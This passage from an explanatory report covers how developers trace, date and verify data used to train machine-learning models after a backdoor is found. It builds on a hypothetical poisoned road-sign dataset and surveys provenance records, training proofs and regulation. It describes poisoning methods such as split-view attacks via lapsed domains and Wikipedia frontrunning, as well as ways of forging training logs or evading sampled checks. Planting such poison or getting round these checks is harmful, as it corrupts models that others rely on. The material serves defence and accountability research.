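That is, $o$ came from $i$ if some intermediate row $m$ connects them. The same tables can be searched in both directions. The road-sign investigator would first trace the 300 flagged images back to their sources, then trace a suspect delivery forward to everything that came from it.

The tables are nearly all zeros, so they compress well. Belhajjame and colleagues compared their tool, TensProv, with an earlier one from *Supporting Better Insights of Data Science Pipelines with Fine-grained Provenance* (2023), which records the history of every cell in a table instead of every row. They used the same three small pipelines as the earlier work:

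| Pipeline | Rows | Steps | Cell-level record, 2023 figures | Cell-level record, 2025 measurement | Row-level record, TensProv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 1,000 | 4 | 20 MB | 187 MB | 0.36 MB |
| Compas (reoffending risk) | 7,214 | 7 | 71 MB | 219 MB | 3.52 MB |
| Census income | 32,561 | 5 | 1,040 MB | 4,012 MB | 10.44 MB |

The two sets of figures for the cell-level tool differ by a factor of three to nine, and the reason isn't clear, though the row-level record is far smaller on either. Capture took the cell-level tool 1.8, 1.4 and 28 seconds, and TensProv less than two seconds each time. The census pipeline's record comes to about 320 bytes per row. At that rate, the 600,000 road signs would need about 190 MB. This is probably too high, because in another test TensProv needed less than 15 MB for a merge of two tables with about 2.5 million rows each. (The paper's text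 and its table disagree about the size of a smaller merge, 29 MB against 6.5 MB, but both are trivial next to the images.)

The 2023 tool's records were enough to answer every provenance question on its developers' list for all three pipelines, so complete records are possible, at least for small tables. TensProv keeps its record in memory for programmers who are still building a pipeline, so the road-sign developer would have to save it to disk to use it in August. Belhajjame and colleagues couldn't run MLInspect, another tool for tracking data through pipelines, on a current version of Python. A developer who needs to read a record years later should store it in a plain format that doesn't depend on the tool.

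### The smallest sufficient record

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a minimum for pretraining data. The developer would record the sources, collection method and licence of each component of the corpus, the filtering and duplicate-removal policies, and the dataset versions that entered training. That is a good description of a corpus. It can't place one sample, though, because nothing in it ties a particular file to its component. For the channel question, each sample needs its own record:

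| Field | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Content hash | The vendor's clean January file and its poisoned July replacement count as one image |
| Source | A July image could have come from a car or from the vendor's second delivery |
| Capture time | Nobody can tell which cars were near the sign when the sticker was on it |
| Ingestion time | The manifests give only a window of months, too wide to match with a delivery or a login |
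| Training time | An image that waited in storage for six months seems to have affected models that never saw it |
| Transformations | A label that a contractor changed looks like the vendor's false label |
| First dataset version | The developer doesn't know which saved dataset is free of the image |
| Runs that used it | Some affected models stay in service, including those built on top of an affected one |

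The developer doesn't have to store all eight fields for every image. If it keeps the manifests and notes the version $v(r)$ that each training run $r$ used, the runs that had access to an image with hash $h$ are

$$R(h) = \{r : h \in M_{v(r)}\}$$

and the training time is the start of the earliest one. The first dataset version follows from the manifests too. That leaves the hash, the source, the capture and ingestion times, and the transformations. At around 200 bytes per image, these come to about 120 MB for the road-sign data.

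An investigator could often do without the capture time, which is easy to fake, but it is useful as a check, because the dates of any honest sample must satisfy

$$t_{\text{capture}} \le t_{\text{ingestion}} \le t_{\text{training}}$$

If an upload's capture date is later than its arrival, the date is false or the clock is faulty, and either is a reason to examine the car. A plausible capture date can still be false.

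### The four accounts with full records

Suppose the road-sign developer kept these records from the start. It looks up the 300 flagged images, and the results depend on which account is true:

| Account | Source of the 300 | Ingestion of the current bytes | First version with these hashes | First run with access to them | Earlier file under the same name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Vendor, first delivery | January | January | January | None |
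| Vehicle | Cars | July | July | July | None |
| Split | Vendor for 180, cars for 120 | January for 180, July for 120 | January for 180, July for 120 | January | None |
| Re-delivery | Vendor, second delivery | July | July | July | A clean image with a different hash |

Each row differs from the others in at least one column. Testing the developer's old models for the backdoor could not distinguish the vehicle account from the re-delivery account, but the two now differ in the source and in the last column. The split account can now be tested even if 180 images were too few to create a working backdoor, because the January images appear in the records either way.

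Capture dates alone can't distinguish the purchase account from the re-delivery account, because the photographs are old in both and their dates suggest January. If re-delivery is the true account, an investigator relying on those dates will withdraw the January and April models, which are clean, and ask the vendor about a delivery in which nothing was wrong. Testing the January model would show that it is clean, but that result also fits a purchase in which the poison was too weak to work until the developer changed its training settings. The hashes settle the question because those of the poisoned files don't appear in the January or April manifests.

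If the vendor sent everything again and altered only the 300, comparing the April and July manifests would list exactly those files among the vendor's images, without any traceback. A developer who runs this comparison at every delivery can ask about the changes before training. It works less well if the vendor has also converted its images to another format, since every hash then changes and the comparison lists all of the vendor's images.

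The records could also expose an intruder who put poisoned files in the vendor's folder. The hashes would change just as they do in a second delivery, but the log would show no delivery at that time. This works only if the intruder cannot write to the log.

Even perfect records can date only the samples someone looks up. Under the split account, if the traceback tool flagged only the 120 images from July, looking those up won't reveal the vendor's 180.

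### How lineage gets lost

Ordinary data processing breaks the chain in several ways, most commonly by removing duplicates. Suppose two vendors delivered the same poisoned picture, one in January and the other in March, and a program kept the March copy. The record then omits the vendor that delivered the picture first, and its date is two months late. A row-level record of the kind Belhajjame and colleagues use would not prevent this if it treats the removal as an ordinary filter. The January copy would become an empty column, which shows that the file was removed but not which surviving file it matched. The developer should attach the source and ingestion time of every removed copy to the copy it keeps.

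With text, the copies may not be identical. *Tracing the Roots* (2026) works out the ancestry of language-model datasets after the fact, and its researchers also built a dataset of about 570,000 instructions from 31 others. They removed samples whose questions matched exactly, then used a statistical method to remove samples whose text largely overlapped. Matching on the question alone would treat a clean answer and a poisoned answer to the same question as duplicates. Which one reaches the model then depends on something as arbitrary as file order, so the record should also show which copy the program discarded.

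If relabelling overwrites the old label and leaves no record of the change, an investigator who finds a false label can't tell whether it came with the image. PROV can represent the relabelled image as a new entity that derives from the old one through an activity associated with the contractor who changed it.

Augmentation adds altered copies of images, such as mirrored or darker ones, to make the training data more varied. Each copy has a new hash that matches nothing the developer received, so it needs a pointer to its original. Belhajjame and colleagues can infer such links "with reasonable accuracy" when a step duplicates or slightly modifies existing rows. That is accurate enough for debugging but weak evidence for an accusation. Many training programs avoid the problem by altering images during training and never saving the copies, so the manifest lists only originals.

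Synthetic data has an extra step to trace. When a language model rewrites a document and the developer trains on the result, a poisoned claim can survive in new words even though the original document's hash appears nowhere in the training set. *IndustryLLM* (2026), on a language model for industrial procurement, shows how much record-keeping this tracing takes. For one type of generated question and answer, its list of records includes the source's answer points, the model checkpoint, eight trial answers with their scores, and the rule for accepting a question. The paper acknowledges that it has not linked its example cases to the training samples that were kept.

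When a dataset is a list of web addresses, its contents change as the pages do, so two developers who download it a year apart may train on different data. The remedy is for the compiler to store a hash of each file in the list, and for the developer to record the download time and the hash of each file received. A mismatch doesn't prove tampering, because websites routinely resize and recompress images. But without either hash, a developer can't establish later whether the poison was already there when the list was compiled.

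The developer has to destroy part of the record only when deleting data for privacy. If a driver withdraws their pictures, for example, the developer has to erase the files even from append-only storage. PROV's "wasInvalidatedBy" relation can record that an image existed and when it ceased to exist. The developer can often keep the hash, a coded source and the dates, which is enough to tell which models used the image. However, a hash is not perfectly anonymous. Anyone who has the photograph can hash it and check whether it was in the dataset, and someone could find a short text such as a phone number by hashing every possibility. A keyed hash reduces that risk because nobody can compute it without a secret.

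### Using provenance to filter poison

Investigators use most of these records after the damage is done. In 2017, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues proposed using them to remove poisoned data before training, in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*. They believed theirs was the first defence of this kind. They reasoned that an attacker usually controls a few devices or accounts rather than random samples, so the developer should judge all the data from one source together.

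The method groups the samples by one field of the provenance record, such as device, firmware version or user account. For each group, it trains one model with the group and one without, and compares their accuracy on a small trusted dataset. If the model trained without the group is more accurate, the method permanently removes the group. This takes one round of training per group, while an older method needed at least one per sample.

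A second version needs no trusted data. It splits each group evenly between the training and evaluation sets, and removes the suspect group from both. In a small simulation, accuracy was 82% with the poison in both halves. Removing it only from the training half lowered accuracy to 78%, because the poisoned evaluation samples now counted as errors, so the method would have kept the bad source. Removing it from both halves raised accuracy to 93%. Finding the matching samples in the evaluation half requires a record of sources.

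Baracaldo and colleagues tested the trusted-data version on simple classifiers, with simulated devices that sent either only honest data or only poison. In one experiment with ten honest and two compromised devices, the poison lowered accuracy by about 20 points without a defence. The method needed at least 120 trusted samples to help, and with 280 its accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on clean data. When each device contributed 100 samples, it stopped helping once half the devices were compromised. With 50 samples per device and a tenth of the devices compromised, the defence lowered accuracy from 85.8% to 83.4%. The researchers warn that wrongly removing an honest group can be harmful.

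The method assumes that nobody can forge the provenance records. It also looks for attacks that lower overall accuracy, which backdoors barely do. Baracaldo and colleagues note that any measure of performance could replace accuracy, so a developer who already has a failure event could compare the attack success rate with and without each source. Poison from several sources would again be a problem, since removing one of them may not change the rate.

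A year later, some of the same researchers proposed a method that needs no record of where samples came from. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) look for poisoned samples by grouping the network's internal responses to the training data. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021) instead extended the provenance record to a graph of the datasets, software and any earlier models that went into a system. An investigator can trace this graph in either direction.

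*DebugLM* (2026) trains a language model to trace its behaviour back to the tag of the dataset responsible. Each of five datasets had its own tag, and four were used for fine-tuning and the fifth for reinforcement learning. Tags could give a model the information about sources that ordinary training leaves out, but the developer assigns them, so any mistake in its records would carry over to the tags. The developer would also need to tag each delivery separately to distinguish the vendor's January files from the July replacements.

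## How signed records and proofs of training resist falsification

Suppose an employee of the road-sign developer replaced 300 of the vendor's images with poisoned copies in July. An employee who can write to the image store can often write to the ingestion log too, so they could log a fake second delivery from the vendor to explain the new hashes. They could also add the poisoned files to the January manifest and recompute every later hash in the chain. The developer's records would then be consistent with one another and would wrongly show the vendor as the source of the poisoned images.

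To catch this employee, an investigator needs evidence the employee couldn't rewrite, such as a signature made with a key the employee never held, a copy of the record at another organisation, or the training run itself, which a checker can partly repeat.

### Signed statements and public logs

A digital signature is a number that a program computes from a file and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly those bytes. An attestation is a signed statement about how someone produced a dataset or model, tied to the content hash of that dataset or model. If the vendor signs a list of hashes with each delivery, the employee can't invent a delivery without the vendor's secret key.

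The holder of a signing key can sign a false statement, or sign a statement in August and date it January. Transparency logs guard against this backdating. They are append-only lists, usually Merkle trees, run by a separate organisation and readable by outsiders. Anyone who saved the log's top hash in January can check in August that the log still contains everything it held then. An entry therefore proves that a statement existed by the time it entered the log, whatever date is written on it.

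Atlas, the framework that Spoczynski and colleagues built, combines signatures and a log with special hardware. They assume that a company rents its computing from an outside provider, whose staff may be malicious, and downloads data and models from sites that may be compromised. A program called the attestation client runs beside each job:

1. When a job takes in a dataset or model, the client hashes it and has a verification service compare the hash with a known good value in the log.
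2. The job runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that shields a program from the machine's own operators and can sign a measurement of the software it is running.
3. When the job ends, the client signs a statement with a key from that environment. The statement contains the hashes of all inputs and outputs, the settings, and the measurements of hardware and software.
4. The statement also contains the hash of each input's own attestation, so a verifier can follow the chain backwards. The client sends it to the transparency log.

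This system would make it hard for the July employee to hide the swap. If they swapped the images between ingestion and training, the hashes in the training statement would differ from those in the ingestion statement, and no signed step would account for the change. They couldn't forge one because the hardware holds the key. An employee who swapped the images before the client first hashed them would succeed unless the vendor had registered its own hashes.

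The system relies on the organisations that run the log and the verification service, on the hardware makers, and on everyone handling their keys properly. Spoczynski and colleagues leave out physical attacks on the hardware and attacks that read secrets from its timing or power use. Most large-scale training happens on graphics processors, which do not yet fully support this kind of attestation. In preliminary tests, Atlas added less than 8% to training time, mostly for writing the records. Those tests covered only the fine-tuning of BERT, an older language model, and of a model that ranks search results, so they are weak evidence of the overhead in a large pretraining run.

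Tan and colleagues focus more on making people check attestations. They propose a gate that every dataset, model or software package must pass before it enters training, fine-tuning or deployment. The gate verifies signatures, scans files, and then allows, quarantines or blocks the item. In their example, a team downloads a model with no signing identity, in a file format that can run code when opened. The gate quarantines the model and records what was missing. An investigator could later use these records to list every item that was admitted on weak evidence. Tan and colleagues plan to measure the delay the gate causes but haven't yet, and they concede that scanning files can't reliably reveal a backdoor in a model.

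### Repeating parts of the training run

A verifier who doesn't trust the developer's hardware or staff can test the developer's account of training against the checkpoints. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) designed such a test in *Proof-of-Learning* to settle disputes about who trained a model. The owner keeps a training log of the kind that Thudi and colleagues later forged. The verifier reruns a few steps it chooses and checks that each one ends close to the next saved checkpoint, allowing for rounding. Rerunning every step would take as much computation as the original training, so the verifier accepts some risk of missing a false step. The researchers argued that working backwards from a stolen model to a convincing log takes at least as much computation as training does.

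Within months, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) described fake logs that took much less computation to produce than honest ones. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) then presented fakes that took even less computation and worked under different settings of the check. A forger can, for example, pick "random" starting parameters that are already close to the finished model, or construct samples whose gradients push the parameters in any direction. The 2022 paper concluded that a provably robust version will require a better understanding of how training works.

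Even if nobody had broken proof-of-learning, it would suit a poisoning investigation poorly because it defends against a thief who wants to use less computation than the real trainer did. A developer hiding poisoned data may be willing to use as much computation as the original training took to produce a false log. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) therefore sets a stricter standard, requiring the check to withstand any forger with a feasible amount of computing power.

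In their scheme, the developer commits to a random seed before training. The seed fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data, so the developer can't choose either one later to suit a false story. After training, the developer gives the verifier the data, the code and the checkpoints. The verifier reruns a few suspicious stretches and applies a much cheaper test to all the others. The cheap test measures how much better the model does on a training sample $d$ than on unseen validation samples $d'$:

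$$\mathcal{M}(d, W) = \mathbb{E}_{d'}\left[L(d', W)\right] - L(d, W)$$

Here $W$ is a checkpoint and $L$ the loss. Choi and colleagues found that language models briefly overfit to data they have just seen. For each stretch of data, the average $\mathcal{M}$ was highest at the next checkpoint and then declined. If the developer invented a checkpoint or trained it on other data, this peak will be missing.

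The test also puts an upper limit on how much of the stated data the developer skipped. The verifier computes the share of stated samples whose rise in $\mathcal{M}$ falls among the lowest 10% of rises for unseen samples. If the developer had skipped the whole stretch, this share would be about 10%. If it is only 2%, the developer skipped at most about a fifth of the stretch.

In experiments with GPT-2 and the Pythia family of language models, the checks added as little as 1.3% to the computation of the original run. But Choi and colleagues concede that an efficient verifier is nearly certain to miss a false dataset that differs from the real one in only a few samples, so it would probably miss the 300 poisoned road signs. The low-computation test also looks for declared data that the developer left out of training. A developer who trained on everything it declared, plus 300 undeclared images,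 would still produce all the expected peaks.

The peaks may be more useful for dating poisoned samples. An investigator with a group of poisoned documents and a full set of checkpoints should be able to tell roughly when the model trained on the documents by finding where $\mathcal{M}$ jumps, even without a log. Choi and colleagues used the peaks to check a stated order and didn't try to date samples of unknown origin. Single samples are much noisier than averages, and road-sign classifiers may not show the effect at all.

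### Proving every step

Zero-knowledge proofs offer a stricter check. A zero-knowledge proof is a short piece of data that lets a checker verify that a computation was done correctly without seeing its private inputs. Akgül and colleagues apply this to fine-tuning. Before training, the developer records a Merkle root of the dataset with an outside notary, along with hashes of the starting model and the training settings. Each entry in the tree covers a sample, its label, its source and its licence. At every step, the developer proves that the minibatch came from the committed dataset and that the update followed the stated rules, within fixed limits on rounding. A final procedure combines these proofs into one.

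If the proof system is sound, the developer can't include even one uncommitted sample undetected. Checking the final proof, a file of about 4 MB, took less than 200 milliseconds. Generating it took longer, at 16.8 seconds per training step in the smaller configuration and 31.2 seconds in the larger. With a batch size of 64, one pass through the English dataset of 200,000 instructions takes 3,125 steps, which would take about 15 hours to prove one after another in the smaller configuration. These figures are for LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the rest of the model fixed. Akgül and colleagues say that proving an update of all the parameters still takes a lot of computation.

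Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, accept a small chance of error in exchange for speed. A separate program runs beside the training code and writes a signed, chained record of each step, with these parts:

- a fingerprint of the parameters and the optimiser's internal state before the step and after it
- a hash of the minibatch, and a hash of every short window of text in it, so that a verifier can look up individual passages
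- for about 1% of steps, the result of rerunning the step on the spot

The record's hash determines which steps the program reruns, so the developer can't know in advance which steps are safe to falsify. The program also measures the size of the compiled training code, because a developer could hide poisoned samples in the code and train on them without declaring any data.

On a language model with 2.02 billion parameters, the system added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use. It was almost certain to detect undeclared sequences in any quantity the researchers considered enough for an effective attack. Choi and colleagues' test was much weaker at finding added data.

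The strength of the guarantee depends on how many steps the cheating affects. If a rerun always exposes a step that used hidden images, a developer who cheats in $m$ steps escapes with probability

$$(1 - 0.01)^m$$

With minibatches of 1,000, the 300 poisoned road signs would appear in about 236 of the 600 steps in one pass through the data. The chance of escaping detection would be about 9% after one pass and practically zero after ten. But a developer who put all 300 into ten steps, and used them only once, would escape detection 90% of the time. Liu and Sharma spread the undeclared sequences evenly over the run in their tests, so it is unclear whether such brief exposure could plant a lasting backdoor.

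They also assume that the developer can't forge or copy the signing program, which they protect mainly by scrambling its code. They suggest replacing it with a cryptographic proof where speed matters less. They make no claim about the run's starting parameters. Akgül and colleagues record a hash of the starting model, which identifies it but doesn't show how its makers trained it. So a poisoned base model, one of the routes Boisvert and colleagues tested on agents, would pass both checks.

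### Showing that a sample was not used

An innocent vendor may need evidence that its files were never used to train a model. Proving this is harder than proving use, because the evidence has to cover the entire run. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) considers the problem for a trust that licenses data to developers. A developer could train on its own scraped data first and then on the trust's data, and a log of only the later training would look perfect. The paper proposes using proof-of-learning, but checking every step amounts to repeating the training. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed proving that a model had not used a given sample as an unsolved problem.

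| Method | What a passed check supports | Tested on | Cost | Can it show that a sample was not used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | Each recorded job used and produced the hashed files | Fine-tuning of BERT and a search-ranking model | Under 8% more training time | Only if signed records cover every job, including those behind the starting model |
| Choi and colleagues | The model came from most of the stated data | GPT-2 and Pythia language models | From 1.3% more computation | No |
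| Akgül and colleagues | Every fine-tuning step used committed samples | LoRA fine-tuning on up to 200,000 instructions | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step | Yes, for the fine-tuning, if the developer reveals the full list of committed hashes |
| Liu and Sharma | The recorded steps are the real ones, with a small chance of error | Language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | Yes, for the recorded run, if the developer opens its data and model |

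The condition in the last column for Akgül and colleagues' method follows from how a Merkle tree works. A short proof shows that an entry is in the tree, but an ordinary tree has no equally short proof that an entry is missing, so the checker needs the whole list. Each entry also combines the sample with its source and licence, so the checker must know or guess those details to search for a particular image. When only the final model is public, Liu and Sharma make the weaker claim that they can catch undeclared data, but not a false claim that the developer withheld a sample.

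All these results concern exact copies. Proof that a model was not trained on an image file does not rule out that it was trained on a copy with one pixel changed. For text, the window hashes in *Training Witnesses* help, since an edit changes only the hashes of the windows that overlap it.

### Poison that was there before the first hash

A sound proof of training shows that the record matches the run. Suppose the purchase account is true and the road-sign developer uses the strongest methods available. It hashes the vendor's images on arrival, logs the root, and proves every training step. The 300 stickered stop signs with false labels pass these checks because the developer declared them and trained on them exactly as stated. In August the proof will confirm that the January model learned from the vendor's files, but it can't show whether those files were poisoned.

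If someone alters a sample before it is first hashed, the altered version is recorded as the genuine one. Hashing earlier leaves less time for such changes. If the vendor signs each file before sending it, nobody can alter the file in transit without detection. Atlas keeps its records in C2PA, a format that first became popular in photography and journalism, and a camera could use it to sign a picture at the moment of capture. This wouldn't help if someone had put a sticker on the physical sign, because the photograph would be authentic. It also wouldn't cover a false label that a contractor added afterwards, unless the contractor signed the label too.

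### What a commitment made before deployment proves

Although a commitment can't show that data are clean, it can show that they are old. Say the road-sign developer sends the Merkle root of its January dataset to an outside log at time $t_0$, before any car uses the classifier at time $t_d$. If a poisoned image's hash $h$ belongs to that dataset, $M_0$, then

$$h \in M_0 \;\Rightarrow\; t_{\text{created}}(h) \le t_0 < t_d$$

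The image existed before the system was in use, so it can't have come from that use. This holds even if the developer's staff later rewrote every internal record, since nobody can add an image to a root that is already in the log. The root is 32 bytes, and the proofs for all 300 images total less than 200 KB. "In use" has to include pilot cars, because if test vehicles sent back pictures in December, a January commitment could contain field data.

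Each of the four accounts gives a different or partly different result:

| Account | Poisoned images in the January commitment | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | All 300 | None came from customers' cars |
| Vehicle | None | They may have come from cars |
| Split | 180 | Those 180 did not come from cars; the other 120 may have |
| Re-delivery | None, but clean images with the same file names are there | They may have come from cars, though the matching names suggest replacement |

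An image's presence in the commitment is much stronger evidence than its absence. An image missing from the January list may have come from a car, but it may also be an old picture that the developer left out or that a program later saved in a different format. A dishonest developer could commit to a clean list in January, secretly train on the 300 images as well, and blame its customers' cars in August.

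Logging the hash of the January model together with the root makes that lie riskier. An investigator can then check the January model file against its hash and run the trigger test on it. If the model has the backdoor, something planted it by January, whatever the list contains. A clean result doesn't rule out poison too weak to work, and only a proof that ties the January run to the January list would be conclusive. Logging both hashes in a single statement also stops the developer from registering several lists in January and revealing only the convenient one.

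If the lists were complete, the developer can also give the intervals between manifests outside dates by repeating the commitment before each retraining. This works because the road-sign developer trains on finished batches. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* points out that Choi and colleagues' protocol doesn't apply when a model learns continuously from data that nobody knows in advance.

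A January commitment doesn't show whether the 300 images came from the cars or from a second vendor delivery in July, so the developer also needs signatures from the sources. If each car signs its uploads with its own key and the vendor signs its deliveries, each of the 300 images will carry either a car's signature or the vendor's. The server can send each car a fresh random number to sign with its upload. This proves that the car signed the upload after receiving the number, though the picture may be older. A tampered car can still sign a poisoned upload, so a signature identifies the device but doesn't prove that the image is clean.

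## Which records developers keep and which rules require them

The road-sign developer in these examples keeps hashes, dated manifests and a commitment recorded in an outside log, but real developers often keep much less. Outsiders can rarely inspect a company's internal records, so the clearest evidence of what developers keep comes from public datasets, especially large image collections gathered from the web.

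### Links whose contents change

Many of these collections are lists of web addresses, each with a caption or label. Republishing billions of pictures would cost too much and raise copyright and privacy problems, so each developer downloads the pictures separately, sometimes years after the list's compiler looked at them. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) how an attacker could exploit this delay. When an owner stops paying for a domain name, it lapses, and anyone can then buy it and put new pictures at the old addresses. The researchers call this split-view poisoning, because the compiler and the developer see different contents at the same address.

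They looked up every domain name in ten datasets published between 2010 and 2022, and found lapsed names in all ten. These are five of them:

| Dataset | Images | On lapsed domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | At least 0.01% | At least 7 |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51% | At least 0.10% | At least 5 |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | At least 0.05% | At least 10 |
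| CC3M | 3.3 million | 1.04% | At least 0.08% | At least 29 |
| PubFig (faces) | 60,000 | 6.48% | At least 0.32% | At least 15 |

Older lists are easier to poison, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000. An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of any of the ten datasets for less than $60 a year.

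The last column comes from an experiment in which Carlini and colleagues bought six lapsed domains per dataset, logged every request for a picture, and answered each with an error message. They counted a download only if one network address requested at least 90% of the dataset's pictures on those domains and at least half of that address's requests were for that dataset. Even by this strict count, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months.

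The attacker can't edit the captions, because they are part of the list, but can choose addresses whose captions suit the attack. If a list of road signs labeled an address "speed limit", the domain's new owner could put a stickered stop sign there, and the label would be false. The researchers simulated this attack on their own copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total. The model they trained misclassified a chosen image 60% of the time. A second attack made a safety filter reject a chosen image more than 90% of the time. Both attacks targeted single images and used no trigger, so they don't show that 1,000 replacements would be enough for a backdoor.

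The new owner could have made the swap at any time between the domain's last change of ownership, which its registration record shows, and the developer's own download. The list's date doesn't narrow this range.

### What hashes would have caught

If whoever compiles a dataset publishes a hash of each picture, the download program can discard any picture that someone has swapped. When Carlini and colleagues began their study, only two of the ten datasets they examined, PubFig and FaceScrub, had such hashes. Neither had an official download program, so the researchers looked at the six most popular unofficial ones for each dataset and found that only one in six checked the hashes. One LAION release contained hashes, but only of the web address and caption text, which would still match after an attacker swapped the picture.

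The maintainers of six datasets, including CC3M and LAION-400M, added SHA-256 hashes of the images after the researchers contacted them. The researchers also added an option to check hashes to img2dataset, the download program that made about three-quarters of the requests they logged. Three large datasets that appeared after the paper's first release did not include hashes.

Requiring exact hash matches discards a lot of good data. Carlini and colleagues had the original CC3M files from 2018 and downloaded from the same addresses again in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. The other 1.8 million, about 62% of those still online, would fail the check, though most had probably changed for harmless reasons. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes and would reject fewer images, but an attacker can design a poisoned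 image to match one.

The researchers also looked for signs that someone had already carried out the attack by searching for domains that had changed both their owner and their images. In CC3M they found one, and its new owner was serving advertisements. Nobody had saved the original files for LAION-400M, so the researchers could not exclude images that were still identical and could only compare numerical summaries of what the images showed. By August 2022, 183 million images had changed, across 4.2 million of the 5.6 million domains. The researchers inspected a few thousand domains and found nothing malicious. But they chose some of those domains because they had the most changed images, and an attacker who needs only 1,000 images might not appear among them.

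Some researchers still rebuild datasets from links. *Theia* (2026) describes downloading 100,000 images from Incidents1M, a collection of disaster and accident pictures that its publishers distribute as a file of labels and web addresses. The download program rejects partial files and error pages, and skips dead links until it has 100,000 intact images. These checks catch damaged files, but an intact image that an attacker had substituted for the original would pass them.

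### Edits timed to a snapshot

Developers get Wikipedia from published copies of the whole encyclopedia instead of from links. A program copies the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Editors undo most vandalism within minutes, but a bad edit made just before the program copies that article stays in the copy permanently. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

The attack depends on knowing when the program will reach a given article. It works through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so the time for article $i$ is roughly

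$$t_i \approx t_0 + (t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}})$$

where $t_0$ is the start of the current copy, which Wikipedia announces, and the other two terms are the article's time and the start time in the previous copy. Most predictions were right to within about 30 minutes, and about 32% of reversions took longer than an hour. The researchers estimated that an attacker could get bad edits into 6.5% of English articles. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They made no edits themselves, and blocked accounts and limits on editing speed would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

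A hash would not help here, because the published copy contains the bad edit and everyone who downloads it gets the same bytes. The researchers estimate that holding each copy back for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch in time from 50% to 90%.

Wikipedia, however, keeps a public list of edits with exact times, a better record than most web sources offer. An investigator who finds a false sentence in a training set can look up when it entered the article and which account added it. The date of the copy is less precise, because the program that makes it needs nearly a day to get through all the articles.

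### Audits of documentation and surveys of practice

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit training data, examined more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023, many of them used for fine-tuning. On popular hosting sites, more than 70% of the entries they checked omitted the licence, and more than half of the licences given were wrong. A licence is far easier to record than a sample's history, so these entries are unlikely to contain enough reliable information to trace a poisoned sample. The audit covered only public datasets and did not look for poison.

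The nearest thing to an audit of company data is a scorecard of what companies publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) rates the makers of large general-purpose models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from changes in the index, which added indicators for data acquisition and usage data and rated companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, companies also scored poorly on data in 2023 and 2024, and in 2025 they did badly on both data acquisition and data properties. Among the six companies rated in all three years, Meta and OpenAI dropped from the top two places to the bottom two.

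These scores measure what companies disclose. A company could score badly and still have an exact internal record of every file, so readers can't tell from the index whether its staff could trace a poisoned sample. The index does show that an outside investigator without the company's cooperation would have little information to use.

Surveys of practitioners show what happens inside companies, but they are small and getting old. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere interviewed staff at 28 organisations and found that 25 lacked suitable tools to protect their machine-learning systems. The interviewees worried about poisoning more than any other attack. In 2021, Sambasivan and colleagues at Google interviewed 53 practitioners in India, Africa and the United States about bad data in general. They reported that 92% had seen at least one "data cascade", in which an early data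 problem caused damage later, and that one of the causes was poor documentation passed between organisations. Both groups chose their interviewees, so the percentages may not hold for the whole industry. Both surveys also predate the chatbots that now learn from millions of users' ratings.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, places most of its duties on providers of high-risk systems, such as programs that sort job applicants. Article 10 requires them to manage their training data properly, including "data collection processes and the origin of data" (Future of Life Institute, *Article 10*). Davenport's *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* quotes the same clause, which adds the original purpose of collection for personal data. That purpose could help separate the two routes, because pictures that cars take while running the service usually have a different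 original purpose from pictures a photographer took for training. But the duty concerns datasets, and the purpose is covered only for personal data.

Article 11 and Annex IV require the provider's technical documentation to describe the training sets in general terms, including their provenance, how the provider obtained and selected the data, and how it labelled and cleaned them. The road-sign developer could meet this requirement with a few pages stating that a vendor supplied some of the images and that cars sent back 100,000 more. Neither provision requires a hash or an ingestion date for each file. Article 18 requires the provider to keep the documentation for ten years but sets no period for keeping the training data.

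Article 15 is the only one of these provisions that mentions data poisoning. It requires high-risk systems to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training set. A provider might choose signed records as one such measure, or rely on filters and keep no per-sample history.

If a system causes a serious incident, Article 73 requires the provider to report it, normally within 15 days, and to investigate. Under the article as adopted in 2024, until the provider has informed the authorities, it also may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This could stop the road-sign developer from overwriting its July model in August. But the article protects the system as it was at the time of the incident, so it wouldn't help recover a January dataset that the developer had replaced in July.

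An amending law passed in July 2026 delayed most of these duties because technical standards were late. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, Articles 10 to 19 now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product. A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems that public authorities will use must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably has little effect until the rules that define a high-risk system apply on the later dates.

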